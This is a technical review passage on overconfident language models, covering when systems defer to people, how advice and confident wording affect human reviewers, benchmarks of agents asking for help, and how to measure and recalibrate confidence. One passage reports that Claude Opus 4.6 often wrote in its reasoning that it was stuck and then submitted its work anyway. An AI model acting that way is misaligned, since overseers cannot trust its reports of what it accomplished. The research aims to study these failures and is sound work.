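The loss from a deferral depends on who receives the case, although Chow's rule treats it as a fixed number. A person may do better than the model on some questions and worse on others. The loss also depends on what the person sees. In the largest experiment on this point, seeing a model's answer did not help people on the questions where the model was least confident, but it still made them surer of themselves.

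### Deferring to a fallible person

Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right on a case and $h$ the person's. Let $a$ be the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Answering then costs $1-p$ on average, and deferring costs $(1-h)+a$, so the system should defer when

$$h - a > p.$$

For example, if the person is right 60% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.05, the system should defer only when the model's chance of being right is below 55%. Chow's rule is the special case in which $h$ and $a$ are the same for every question, so that $d = 1-h+a$.

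If the confidence score used for $p$ is too high, the system keeps some cases that the person would handle better, and each adds $h-a-p$ to the expected cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of this in *Act or Escalate?* for a person who is always right. If the model overstates every probability by the same amount, the effective threshold falls by that amount, and the expected cost rises with the size of the error.

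*Learning to defer* means training a system to compare itself with the person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, for this approach. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and trains the system to spread a total of 100% over the list. For a training example with correct answer $y$, the loss is

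$$-\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert is right}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where $s_y$ and $s_{\text{defer}}$ are the shares that the system gives to the correct answer and to "defer". Every example rewards a larger share for the correct answer, and examples that the expert got right also reward a larger share for "defer". With enough data, the shares become proportional to the chance that each answer is right and the chance that the expert is right. If the two possible answers have chances of 55% and 45% and the expert is right 60% of the time, the shares are about 34%, 28% and 38%, so the system defers.

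This training uses outcomes, so a model's inflated stated confidence doesn't affect it. However, it needs the expert's answers to the training questions, and the result may not suit a different expert. An operator who knows only a commercial model's stated confidence and roughly how accurate the staff are has to compare the two directly.

### An example with limited human time

Sun and colleagues published enough detail from their advice experiment for a worked example. People answered before they saw any advice, and "sure" in the table means their confidence was above the median.

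| Model's confidence | Person | Share of questions | Person right | Model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or lower | Unsure | 20% | 54.3% | 50.1% | +4.2 points |
| 90% or lower | Sure | 16% | 67.7% | 51.8% | +15.9 points |
| Above 90% | Unsure | 30% | 54.5% | 76.5% | −22.0 points |
| Above 90% | Sure | 34% | 74.5% | 79.8% | −5.3 points |

The model is right 68.4% of the time when it answers every question, compared with 63.5% for people alone. If the system defers to people on the 36% of questions where the model's confidence is 90% or lower, accuracy rises to 71.9%, because people get 60.4% of those questions right and the model gets 50.9%. Deferral is worthwhile as long as the penalty for asking a person is less than 0.095, the difference between those last two accuracies.

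An operator who compared the inflated stated confidence with the person's 60% would miss this gain, because the system would keep nearly all of these questions.

Suppose people have time for only 16% of the questions. Deferring a random selection from the low-confidence group would raise accuracy by about 1.6 points. Deferring the questions people are sure about would raise it by 2.6 points, about three-quarters of the gain from deferring the whole group. When time is short, the system should defer the cases where the person's advantage is greatest, which may not be those where the model is least confident. To find them, it needs a record of which kinds of question people answer well, or a quick way for people to skip questions they don't know.

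Deferral works in this example because people and models were unsure about different questions. The correlation between their confidence levels was only 0.082. Even when the model's confidence was 90% or lower, people were sure of their own answer 46% of the time, compared with 54% when the model's confidence was higher. If people had been unsure about the same questions as the model, most deferred cases would have been in the top row of the table, where deferring gains little.

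### What happens when people see the model's answer

In the advice experiment, which did not test deferral, each person answered ten questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then had a chance to revise both. One group got no new information before revising. A second group saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with the model chosen at random for each question, and a third saw the answer along with the model's stated confidence. The bonus rules were the same as in the earlier experiment. The main analysis covers 1,161 of the 1,364 people who completed the experiment.

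| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with no advice, seeing only the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence gap by 4.2 points. When people also saw the model's confidence, the increases over no advice were 7.1 and 7.6 points. The difference in overconfidence between the two kinds of advice was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

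The benefit came entirely from advice with a stated confidence above 90%, which raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points and changed the overconfidence gap by between −1 and +4 points. Advice with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% lowered accuracy by about 3 points, which is not clearly different from zero. It also raised the overconfidence gap by 13 points when it included only the answer and by 16 points when it included both the answer and the confidence.

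People who could see the models' stated confidence hardly distinguished between 80% to 90% and higher levels. The estimates imply that seeing an answer with its stated confidence raised people's own confidence by about 13 points in the lower range and about 17 points in the higher one, although the models were about 27 points more accurate in the higher range. People's trust was reasonable, since a reader who takes 85% at face value should trust the answer, but the compressed scale hid how much less accurate the lower-range answers were.

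The published estimates can also be split by both the model's confidence and the person's:

| Model's confidence | Person | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, answer and confidence | Gap, answer only | Gap, answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or lower | Unsure | −3.8 | −2.5 | +18.8 | +22.9 |
| 90% or lower | Sure | −4.9 | −3.9 | +7.1 | +4.7 |
| Above 90% | Unsure | +15.1 | +21.2 | +0.6 | +8.5 |
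| Above 90% | Sure | +5.1 | +5.6 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

*Effects in percentage points, compared with no advice.*

Sun and colleagues warn that advice can be counterproductive when both the person and the model are unsure. In that case, overconfidence rose by about 20 points and accuracy fell, though the accuracy estimates are imprecise. But accuracy fell at least as much when the person was sure and the model was not, so the harm seems to come from the model's low confidence.

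The harm from overconfidence depends on what people do next. If they only have to give an answer, more accuracy is better. But if they also decide how much money or effort to stake on it, Sun and colleagues show with an economic model that extra confidence can cancel the benefit of the extra accuracy.

A system can defer a case without showing the model's answer, but an escalated case often includes the model's draft. The person then sees the model's advice only on the cases where it is least reliable. In the worked example, if the draft lowered people's accuracy on deferred questions by 3 points, overall accuracy would fall from 71.9% to about 70.8%, erasing about a third of the benefit of deferral. People who worked on every question with the model's answer shown did no better, reaching 69% to 70%, barely above the model's own accuracy.

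People may also put in less effort when they expect an answer. Across all ten rounds, the group that saw both answers and confidence spent less time on their own first answers than the other groups did. This difference did not appear in the first round, so the habit seems to have developed during the experiment.

### Advice and "I don't know"

A person who receives a deferred case should also be able to decline it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

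In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. In another, access to AI lowered accuracy from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were at least 50% likely to be right. With a reminder before each question, people who could ask for advice declined 8% of the time, compared with 2% without the payments. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments. Among people with access to advice, the payments also reduced how often they asked for it and raised their accuracy.

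In the final experiment, people saw the advice automatically, which is closer to how they would receive a draft answer. Without payments, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they saw no advice.

The researchers deliberately used a weak model on questions it would get wrong, so these figures do not measure how much harm AI advice does in general. Some stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The design is still relevant to deferral, which also selects cases where the model is likely to be wrong. If a draft discourages reviewers from admitting that they don't know the answer, they will not pass the case to someone who knows it.

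### Confident wording

Most models don't state their confidence as a number unless asked, so people judge certainty from the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to answer multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" to show how certain they were. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its most strongly worded answers, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs, and were about equally accurate whatever wording they used.

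The researchers then showed bilingual people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. People relied less on hedged answers, but they relied on answers with no expression of certainty even more than on strongly worded ones. Operators therefore cannot assume that people will treat an answer without a confidence label as neutral.

The same hedge may also have different effects in different languages. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, so the risk of relying on a wrong answer remained high in both languages.

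An AI's stated certainty can have only a small effect on how sure people feel about their decisions. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The type of explanation they received made no difference.

### When agents ask for help

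An agent has to notice that it needs help before it can ask. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two ways coding agents can misjudge this. In *over-persistence*, an agent keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it is blocked. In *premature handoff*, it gives up before it has that evidence or when it could still fix the problem.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask about the right things. They removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, a database task might require the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps become apparent only once the agent starts working. The agent can question a simulated person, who replies only if the question concerns one of the gaps. Agents almost never succeed without asking.

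| | Success with full information | Success when the agent must ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
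| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

*Success means a correct result in at least one of three attempts.*

The agents failed for different reasons. GPT models usually did not detect that anything was missing, which fits the worry about overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better calibration would not fix that problem, because the model had recognized its uncertainty but did not act on it.

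Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 38%. These appear to be success rates, and since an agent normally needs every missing detail to complete a task, the best agents must now find most of those details. The scores don't measure how many unnecessary questions the agents ask.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the software and instructions around it. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Codex software running GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7% of tasks with its usual instructions. When the researchers told it that it would fail unless it asked questions, and barred it from inferring answers from the code, it succeeded on 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same change helped Claude Code much less, raising its success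 rate to only 12%. An operator can therefore change how often an agent asks without changing the model, but has to test the instructions on each system.

Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Its questions and success rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system of several coding agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

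### Overconfidence and the decision to escalate

An overconfident model can still be willing to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations and approving loans. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then asked it to make a prediction and choose whether to act on it or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

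This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for GPT-5 nano, so two models from the same family would handle the same case very differently. For Mixtral 8x7B, it was above 100%, meaning the fitted line predicts frequent escalation even when the rule is never wrong.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and looked at how often the models escalated. The models appeared overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. But this confidence did not predict their thresholds for escalating. Mixtral was the most overconfident, with an implied accuracy of 97%, yet it was among the most willing to escalate. GPT-5 mini's implied accuracy was almost right on average, but it acted even when its chance of being right was low. Overconfidence keeps cases from people most directly when software compares the model's confidence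 score with a fixed threshold. When the model itself decides whether to escalate, its willingness to do so also matters.

Telling the models how bad an error was compared with escalating helped some of them. When an error was four times as bad, the best policy was to escalate whenever the chance of being right was below 75%. GPT-5 mini made the right choice 65% of the time with its usual prompt and 87% when it was told how the two compared and reasoned for longer. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of weighing errors against escalation raised its score to essentially 100%, even on a type of decision that was not in its training. Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made one up. The training taught it to apply the rule but did not give it a reliable estimate of its chance of being right.

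*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model. The agent keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands the task over when the expected benefit outweighs the downside. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on how well calibrated that estimate is.

### What questions cost

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) count four burdens of asking a person: the interruption, the time needed to answer, the delay while the agent waits, and the agent's own effort if it searches for the information first. In the paper, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time.

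Searching can spare the person a question, but each failure makes another search less promising. Let $r$ be the chance that the information is in the agent's records, and $s$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$\frac{r\,s\,(1-s)^k}{1-r+r(1-s)^k}.$$

If $r$ and $s$ are both 50%, the first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point asking a person becomes better than searching again.

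The model also shows that an agent's uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it continues. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so no method that scores each agent separately can always find the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules. The simulations assume that people always answer correctly and that the system has the correct values of probabilities such as $r$ and $s$, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

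A simpler approach is to limit the number or burden of interruptions per task, which *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) calls an interruption budget. Grouping questions also reduces interruptions, but *Calm Agent* (2026) notes that this can delay an urgent question. With either approach, an overconfident agent may not ask its most useful question, while another agent takes up the person's time with questions it could have answered itself.

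### What to show the person

When a deferred question has a short answer, hiding the model's draft is probably the safest choice. In the advice experiment, people were more accurate than the models on low-confidence questions, and seeing the models' answers did not help them. They had already answered once before seeing the models' answers, so asking people to answer first is not enough protection. Hiding the draft is harder to justify when the draft would save a lot of work, as with a long document or a code change that a person can test.

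An operator who does show the draft could recalibrate the stated confidence first. People would then see 51% and 78% where they now see about 85% and 95%, which would make the difference much easier to notice. On a yes-or-no question, 51% also shows that the draft is little better than a guess. But the advice experiment did not test recalibrated numbers, and people might still be drawn to the answer itself. Another option is to show arguments for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that this improved people's accuracy in one of their two studies when the model was wrong, but it had no overall advantage.

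The system can also route cases by type, using past results to send people the kinds of case they handle better. This doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch errors that an average would hide. In the escalation study, GPT-5 mini's implied accuracy was close to correct overall, but it was as much as 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one content-moderation condition. The system can also group cases by what information is missing. Matsnev's agents, for example, asked the user whenever their uncertainty about the request passed a threshold. Routing by type requires enough graded cases of each type from both the model and the people. It also treats all cases of the same type alike, so the system still needs a confidence score that ranks them well to choose among them.

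## How to detect and measure the asymmetry

To find out whether a model is most overconfident when it is least sure, a tester has to compare its confidence with its accuracy at each confidence level. This requires far more low-confidence answers than most benchmarks produce. It also requires reliable grading, because a grader that rejects correct answers makes any model look overconfident.

### A test in six steps

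1. Choose questions that range from very easy to nearly impossible, and ask for a confidence with every answer. Tell the model which number means a guess, such as 25% for four options.
2. Sort the answers by confidence, divide them into bands of equal size, and plot the overconfidence gap for each band.
3. Fit a straight line of accuracy against confidence. A slope above 1 means that the gap grows as confidence falls. Then fit a curve and check whether it matches the bands better.
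4. Sort the same questions by difficulty, using a measure that doesn't depend on the model under test, and plot the gap again. LifeEval's life tables provide such a measure, and the failure rate of other models is a rougher substitute.
5. Take only the doubtful answers, meaning those near or below the system's threshold, and measure AUROC among them.
6. Repeat the test on unfamiliar inputs, such as new topics or requests with missing details.

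Steps 2 and 3 test the first premise of the worry about deferral, that overconfidence grows as certainty falls. Step 5 tests the second, that low scores are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Step 4 tests for a hard-easy effect, which a model can show even if its low confidence scores are accurate.

### Filling the low end of the scale

Models rarely use the whole confidence scale unless prompted to. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three question sets. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. Scores like these can't be split into bands with equal numbers of answers, because there is no way to rank answers that share a score. The best alternative is to give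 each common value its own band and group the rare ones.

Changing the confidence scale may help a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence was more informative on a scale from 0 to 20. A measure of efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this measure is not well defined for open-ended questions, which made up part of the test. A tester could try both scales on a small sample and compare AUROC.

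A more dependable method is to choose which answers to grade by their confidence scores. Collecting these scores takes little work compared with grading, so a tester can ask the model many questions and then grade an equal number of answers from each confidence band. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes a selection of this kind. GPT-4o was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 selected evenly across confidence levels. The accuracy within each band is still a fair estimate, but the overall figures apply only to the selected questions. To recover the model's normal accuracy, the tester has to weight each band's accuracy by its share of all answers.

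### How many answers a band needs

If a band holds $n$ answers and a share $p$ of them are right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The error is largest when accuracy is 50%, and low-confidence answers often have roughly that accuracy. The last column shows how many questions a tester would need if 3% of the model's answers fell in the band and the tester did not select for them.

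| Answers in the band | Standard error at 50% accuracy | 95% interval | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 points | ±18 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 points | ±10 points | 3,300 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±5 points | 13,300 |

With 30 answers, a model with a true gap of 10 points could easily appear to have no gap or a gap of 25 points. Comparing two bands combines the errors of both, so even with 400 answers in each, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. These formulas also overstate precision when a test counts repeated answers to the same question separately.

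Measuring how well a score ranks answers within a confidence band also takes hundreds of answers. The measured AUROC of a useless score has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and 0.03 with 200 of each. Even a perfectly calibrated score spread between 60% and 80% has an AUROC of only about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a useless score. So 100 answers are too few to reliably distinguish a good score from a useless one, but 400 would usually be enough.

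Expected calibration error (ECE) can stay low even when a model is badly overconfident in one confidence band, because it weights each band's gap by its share of the answers. The gap in that band therefore needs to be measured separately. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 970 answers and reports 60% confidence on 30 others, of which only 6 are right. The gap in that band is 40 points, but it adds just 1.2 points to ECE. A band with 3% of the answers can add at most 3 points.

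An interval around ECE can also miss the problem. The method in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the variance within each bin, so a bin with only one answer contributes zero variance, as if its gap were known exactly. A similar calculation works well for a single band with enough answers. The standard error of the band's gap is the standard deviation of the differences between each outcome (1 or 0) and its confidence, divided by the square root of $n$, the number of answers in the band.

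### Where a straight line misleads

A slope above 1 does not prove that the gap keeps growing all the way down. This imaginary model has four bands of equal size:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Actual gap | Gap from fitted line | Gap from fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 1 point | 9 points | 2 points |
| 85% | 64% | 21 points | 11 points | 17 points |
| 75% | 60% | 15 points | 12 points | 19 points |
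| 65% | 56% | 9 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The gap peaks at 85% confidence and then shrinks, much as it did for three of the leading models in the September 2026 audit of question-answering agents. The line, which has a slope of 1.18, puts the largest gap at 65%. A quadratic curve shows the peak but puts it one band too low. Curves can also bend to fit chance variation, so the tester should check the fit on answers not used to produce it.

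### Grading faults

A fault in grading could produce a result like the one Ghosh and Panday reported in February 2026 in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*. They ran 24,000 trials with four models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 was the least accurate, at 23.3%, and the most overconfident, with a mean confidence of 95.7%. They concluded that weaker models overestimate their accuracy more, as the Dunning-Kruger effect would predict.

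Kimi K2's scores are hard to believe. The table compares them with those in Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

| Test | Ghosh and Panday | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 6.6% | 94.6% |
| TriviaQA (open-ended trivia) | 3.9% | 85.1% |
| ARC (science questions) | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 39.3% | 89.5% |

*Moonshot's first three figures are for the base model, and its ARC figure covers only the harder questions. The MMLU figure is for the instruction-trained model.*

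HellaSwag has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. With 1,500 questions, a score of 6.6% is about 16 standard errors below that. The software much more likely misread or misgraded the answers than the model fell for tempting wrong options. Such options might pull a weak model somewhat below chance, but this model's developer reports 94.6%. Ghosh and Panday do not describe how they extracted answers from the replies or graded them.

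The paper also reports standard deviations for confidence that are impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores on that scale with a mean of $m$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with a mean of 86.0, the limit is 34.7, but the paper reports 41.0 and treats it as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence well. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is 7.1, but the paper reports 16.1. Either some recorded scores were outside the scale or the calculation was wrong.

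The pattern mostly disappears without Kimi K2. The other three models were 81%, 75% and 71% accurate, with gaps of 19, 11 and 27 points. Even if the pattern held, it would be a comparison between models, so it could not show whether any single model is most overconfident when it is least sure.

Cacioli found and corrected a grading fault in earlier versions of his paper. The automatic grader had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, because it rejected replies that gave the right name inside a longer sentence. Correcting the grades raised the four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 points. Mistral's confidence, which had seemed the most informative of the four, fell to third.

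Grading errors can also hide or exaggerate the asymmetry. If a grader misses 20% of right answers at every confidence level, measured accuracy and the measured slope are both 80% of their true values. A true slope of 1.2 becomes 0.96, which reverses the conclusion even though the model looks more overconfident overall. If the grader mostly misses right answers given at low confidence, perhaps because they are longer and contain more caveats, the measured slope is too steep. A tester should grade some answers by hand in every confidence band, and compare overall accuracy with both random guessing and the developer's published scores.

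### Hedged and missing replies

Researchers often discard replies that don't fit the expected format, including some of those in which a model expresses the most doubt. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies that said things like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned a way to score them and did not want to invent one afterward. They also dropped unreadable replies and a few that gave every option zero confidence. Keeping only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form then reduced their trivia set from 3,270 to 2,503. Fifty-four replies are few in a study of this size, but they could matter in a low-confidence band that contains few answers.

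Different measures may also cover different replies. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts a refusal to answer as zero confidence when calculating AUROC but leaves refusals out of ECE. A model that refuses often could then score well on AUROC, while its ECE would cover only the questions it answered.

When a model hedges without giving a number, asking again for a best guess and a confidence level is better than dropping the reply. Suppose a model gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero. It hedges on another 40 questions, and when asked again, it reports 50% confidence on these too but gets only 10 right. It has now answered 30 of 80 questions correctly, or 37.5%, so the gap is 12.5 points. The tester would have missed this gap by dropping the hedged replies. The number of replies that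 needed a second request is worth reporting separately, since a deferral system could defer them instead of asking again.

### Pooling easy and hard benchmarks

A confidence score can appear to separate right answers from wrong ones when it only separates easy benchmarks from hard ones. Suppose a model answers two benchmarks of 100 questions each. It reports 90% confidence on every question of the easy one and gets 90 right, then reports 70% on every question of the hard one and gets 50 right. Its confidence never varies within a benchmark, so the AUROC for each is 0.5, but pooling the answers raises it to 0.74. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern within each group.

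You can check by calculating the results both ways. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had six general-purpose models decide whether to flag content as unsafe, using about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. The table shows the error rate when a system keeps only the most confident half of the decisions, measured by token probability.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Most confident half overall | Most confident half of each benchmark |
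|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 29.9% |

The last column is much lower than the first for every model, so the confidence scores do rank items within benchmarks. The two columns would match if the scores differed only between benchmarks. Pooling the benchmarks made Qwen2.5-7B look slightly better than it was and OLMo 2 look clearly worse. OLMo 2 was probably too confident on benchmarks where it did badly, such as one where it missed 94% of the harmful items.

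The overall ECE also depends on the mix of cases in a benchmark. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless content, so its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Hu used equal numbers of each, which gives an overall ECE of about 0.37. On a website where only 5% of posts were harmful, it would be about 0.7.

Pooled figures are appropriate when the system will also compare cases across the pooled groups. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one token-based score had an AUROC of 0.80 for answers to different questions but only 0.58 for answers to the same question. The pooled figure was also 0.80 because about 99% of the comparisons were between different questions. The pooled figure is relevant to deciding which questions to defer, but not to choosing the best of several attempts at one question.

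Which confidence score is better can also depend on the mix of tasks. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 confidence scores for one language model on four tasks. On held-out data, it found 66 pairs in which one score did better than the other on every task but worse on some mixture of them. The paper's method can certify that the better score stays better for every possible mix, but only if the answers within each task stay the same. It doesn't cover new kinds of questions within a task, so unfamiliar inputs still need a separate test.

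### Separating habit from signal

Each model has a habitual confidence level, which may have little to do with whether a particular answer is right. Cacioli illustrates this with two imaginary models. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

A simple regression separates a model's usual level from its signal about each answer. For answer $j$ from model $i$, let $c_{ij}$ be the confidence and $\bar c_i$ the model's average confidence, and fit

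$$\text{correct}_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta_i\,(c_{ij} - \bar c_i).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the model's accuracy, so $\bar c_i - \alpha_i$ is its overall gap. The slope $\beta_i$, its confidence gradient, depends only on how confidence varies around the model's usual level. Model B has an overall gap of 8 points and a gradient of about 2.9. Model A has no overall gap, and its gradient is undefined because its confidence never changes.

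Fitting one line to the combined answers of several models can produce a slope that none of them has individually. Suppose one model always reports 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always reports 75% and is right half the time. A line through their combined answers has a slope of 2, which looks like strong evidence of the asymmetry. But each model's confidence never varies, so an operator using either model alone could not use it to choose which answers to defer. Lee found a similar contrast in the age-matching task, where average confidence differed widely between models but confidence was of little use in judging individual answers.

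### Auditing accepted answers

Once a system is in use, people review the cases it defers, but errors among the answers it accepts may go unnoticed. In the *Safety-Flag* results, between 4% and 33% of the decisions in the most confident half were wrong. User complaints don't reliably reveal these errors, because users report only the ones they notice, so the operator needs people to check a random sample of accepted answers.

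It is best to sample each confidence band separately, because the band just above the threshold may have few answers and many errors. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 answers in a month and the operator audits 400:

| Confidence | Accepted | Audited | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or above | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 85% to 94% | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. Dividing the 64 errors by 400 would give 16%, which is too high because the audit deliberately oversampled the lower band. A simple random sample of 400 would estimate the overall rate about as precisely, but it would include only about 40 answers from the lower band, raising that band's standard error from 3 points to 7.

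Where possible, reviewers should work without seeing the model's answer or confidence, since both can influence their judgment. Mixing audited answers with deferred cases hides which ones the system accepted. The operator can also record the answer the model would have given to each deferred case and grade it afterward. This provides data at the low end of the confidence scale and shows how many deferrals were unnecessary.

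Very low error rates take larger samples to confirm. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the answers in a band are wrong, an operator has to audit about 300 of them and find no errors.

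## Recalibration, better signals and training

An operator who finds that a model's low scores are inflated can recalibrate them without changing the model. If the low scores also rank answers badly, recalibration won't fix the ranking, and the operator needs a better score or a better-trained model. Both take more work than recalibration. Training can also lower the model's accuracy or teach it to stop attempting hard questions, and much of the benefit may disappear on unfamiliar tasks.

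### Correcting the scale

Recalibration methods differ in the shapes of error they can correct. The differences are easiest to see in log odds, written $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a single confidence score $p$, temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$, and Platt scaling, in a common form, has two, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{temperature: } \operatorname{logit}(p') = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}, \qquad \text{Platt: } \operatorname{logit}(p') = a\,\operatorname{logit}(p) + b.$$

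*Isotonic regression* fits a set of steps to the graded answers without assuming a particular curve. It chooses the best-fitting steps that never go down as the raw score rises.

The table shows each method applied to the advice experiment by Sun and colleagues, where stated confidence was roughly 95% for 64% of answers and 85% for the rest.

| | Stated confidence 95% | Stated confidence 85% |
|---|---|---|
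| Actual accuracy | 78% | 51% |
| After temperature scaling ($T$ = 2.9) | 73% | 65% |
| After Platt scaling ($a$ = 1.01, $b$ = −1.72) | 78% | 51% |
| After isotonic regression | 78% | 51% |

Temperature scaling has to use the same number to lower both scores, so it leaves a gap of 14 points in the less confident group. An operator who wanted at least a 70% chance of being right would still make the correct decision about both groups, but one who wanted at least 60% would wrongly accept the less confident group.

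Platt scaling fits this case because the error is almost constant in log odds. Stated confidence is 17 points too high in one group and 34 in the other, but the stated odds are about 5.4 times too high in both. A gap that grows as confidence falls can therefore be a nearly constant error in log odds, which Platt scaling's two parameters are enough to remove.

Methods such as Platt scaling are not enough when the gap between confidence and accuracy is largest in the middle of the confidence range. The imaginary four-band model from earlier was right 94%, 64%, 60% and 56% of the time at 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% confidence. Platt scaling would change those confidence scores to 89%, 74%, 61% and 50%, which leaves the 85% band about 10 points too high. Isotonic regression would match the accuracy of all four bands, given enough data.

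### When few answers have low scores

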